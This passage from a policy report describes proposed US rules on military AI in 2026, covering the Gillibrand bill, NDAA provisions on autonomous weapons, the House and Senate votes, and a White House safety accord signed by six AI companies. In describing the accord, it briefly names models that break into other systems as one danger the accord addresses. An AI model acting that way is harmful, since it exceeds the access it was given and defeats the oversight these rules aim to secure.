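Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would also restrict AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. No other lawmaker had signed on to the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), but she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

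That bill is the most likely route to a law, because Congress passes a version of it every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its 2027 draft on 10 June and included rules on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The rules would require that operators be able to intervene in autonomous weapons and that the military record the data and logic behind each choice of target. They would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Slotkin told NOTUS that she saw the committee's acceptance of such rules as a sign that both parties wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits".

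The records would help investigators find out why a system chose the wrong building, but the rules do not guarantee an officer any minimum time to check that choice. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The rules with the best chance of passing are therefore weakest on surveillance, where a buyer turned down by one lab can most easily find another model.

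The House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping those weapons.

A Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). Democrats had written much of the AI text but voted against starting the debate, and their leader cited the military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. The bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on a fight over a different provision.

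A supplier deciding on a contract now cannot rely on any of these limits. An American law also would not bind a foreign army. Export controls could stop American companies from supplying that army, but they would have little effect on a Chinese developer or on a model that anyone can already download.

### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September does not restrict what customers may do with a model. Mascellino lists its four layers: controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. These layers address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could keep all these commitments and still supply a model for the location-data project.

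The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration's promise about surveillance is also narrow. The White House said in June that national security agencies would never use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people", but analysing purchased data is probably lawful.

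The accord may still be useful because the companies that signed it agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They include xAI, which was outside the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of safety information in May. The companies could use the meetings to discuss what a safe targeting system needs, such as how much time an officer should get to review each strike. But Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, half of the Pentagon's eight suppliers of classified AI, did not sign.
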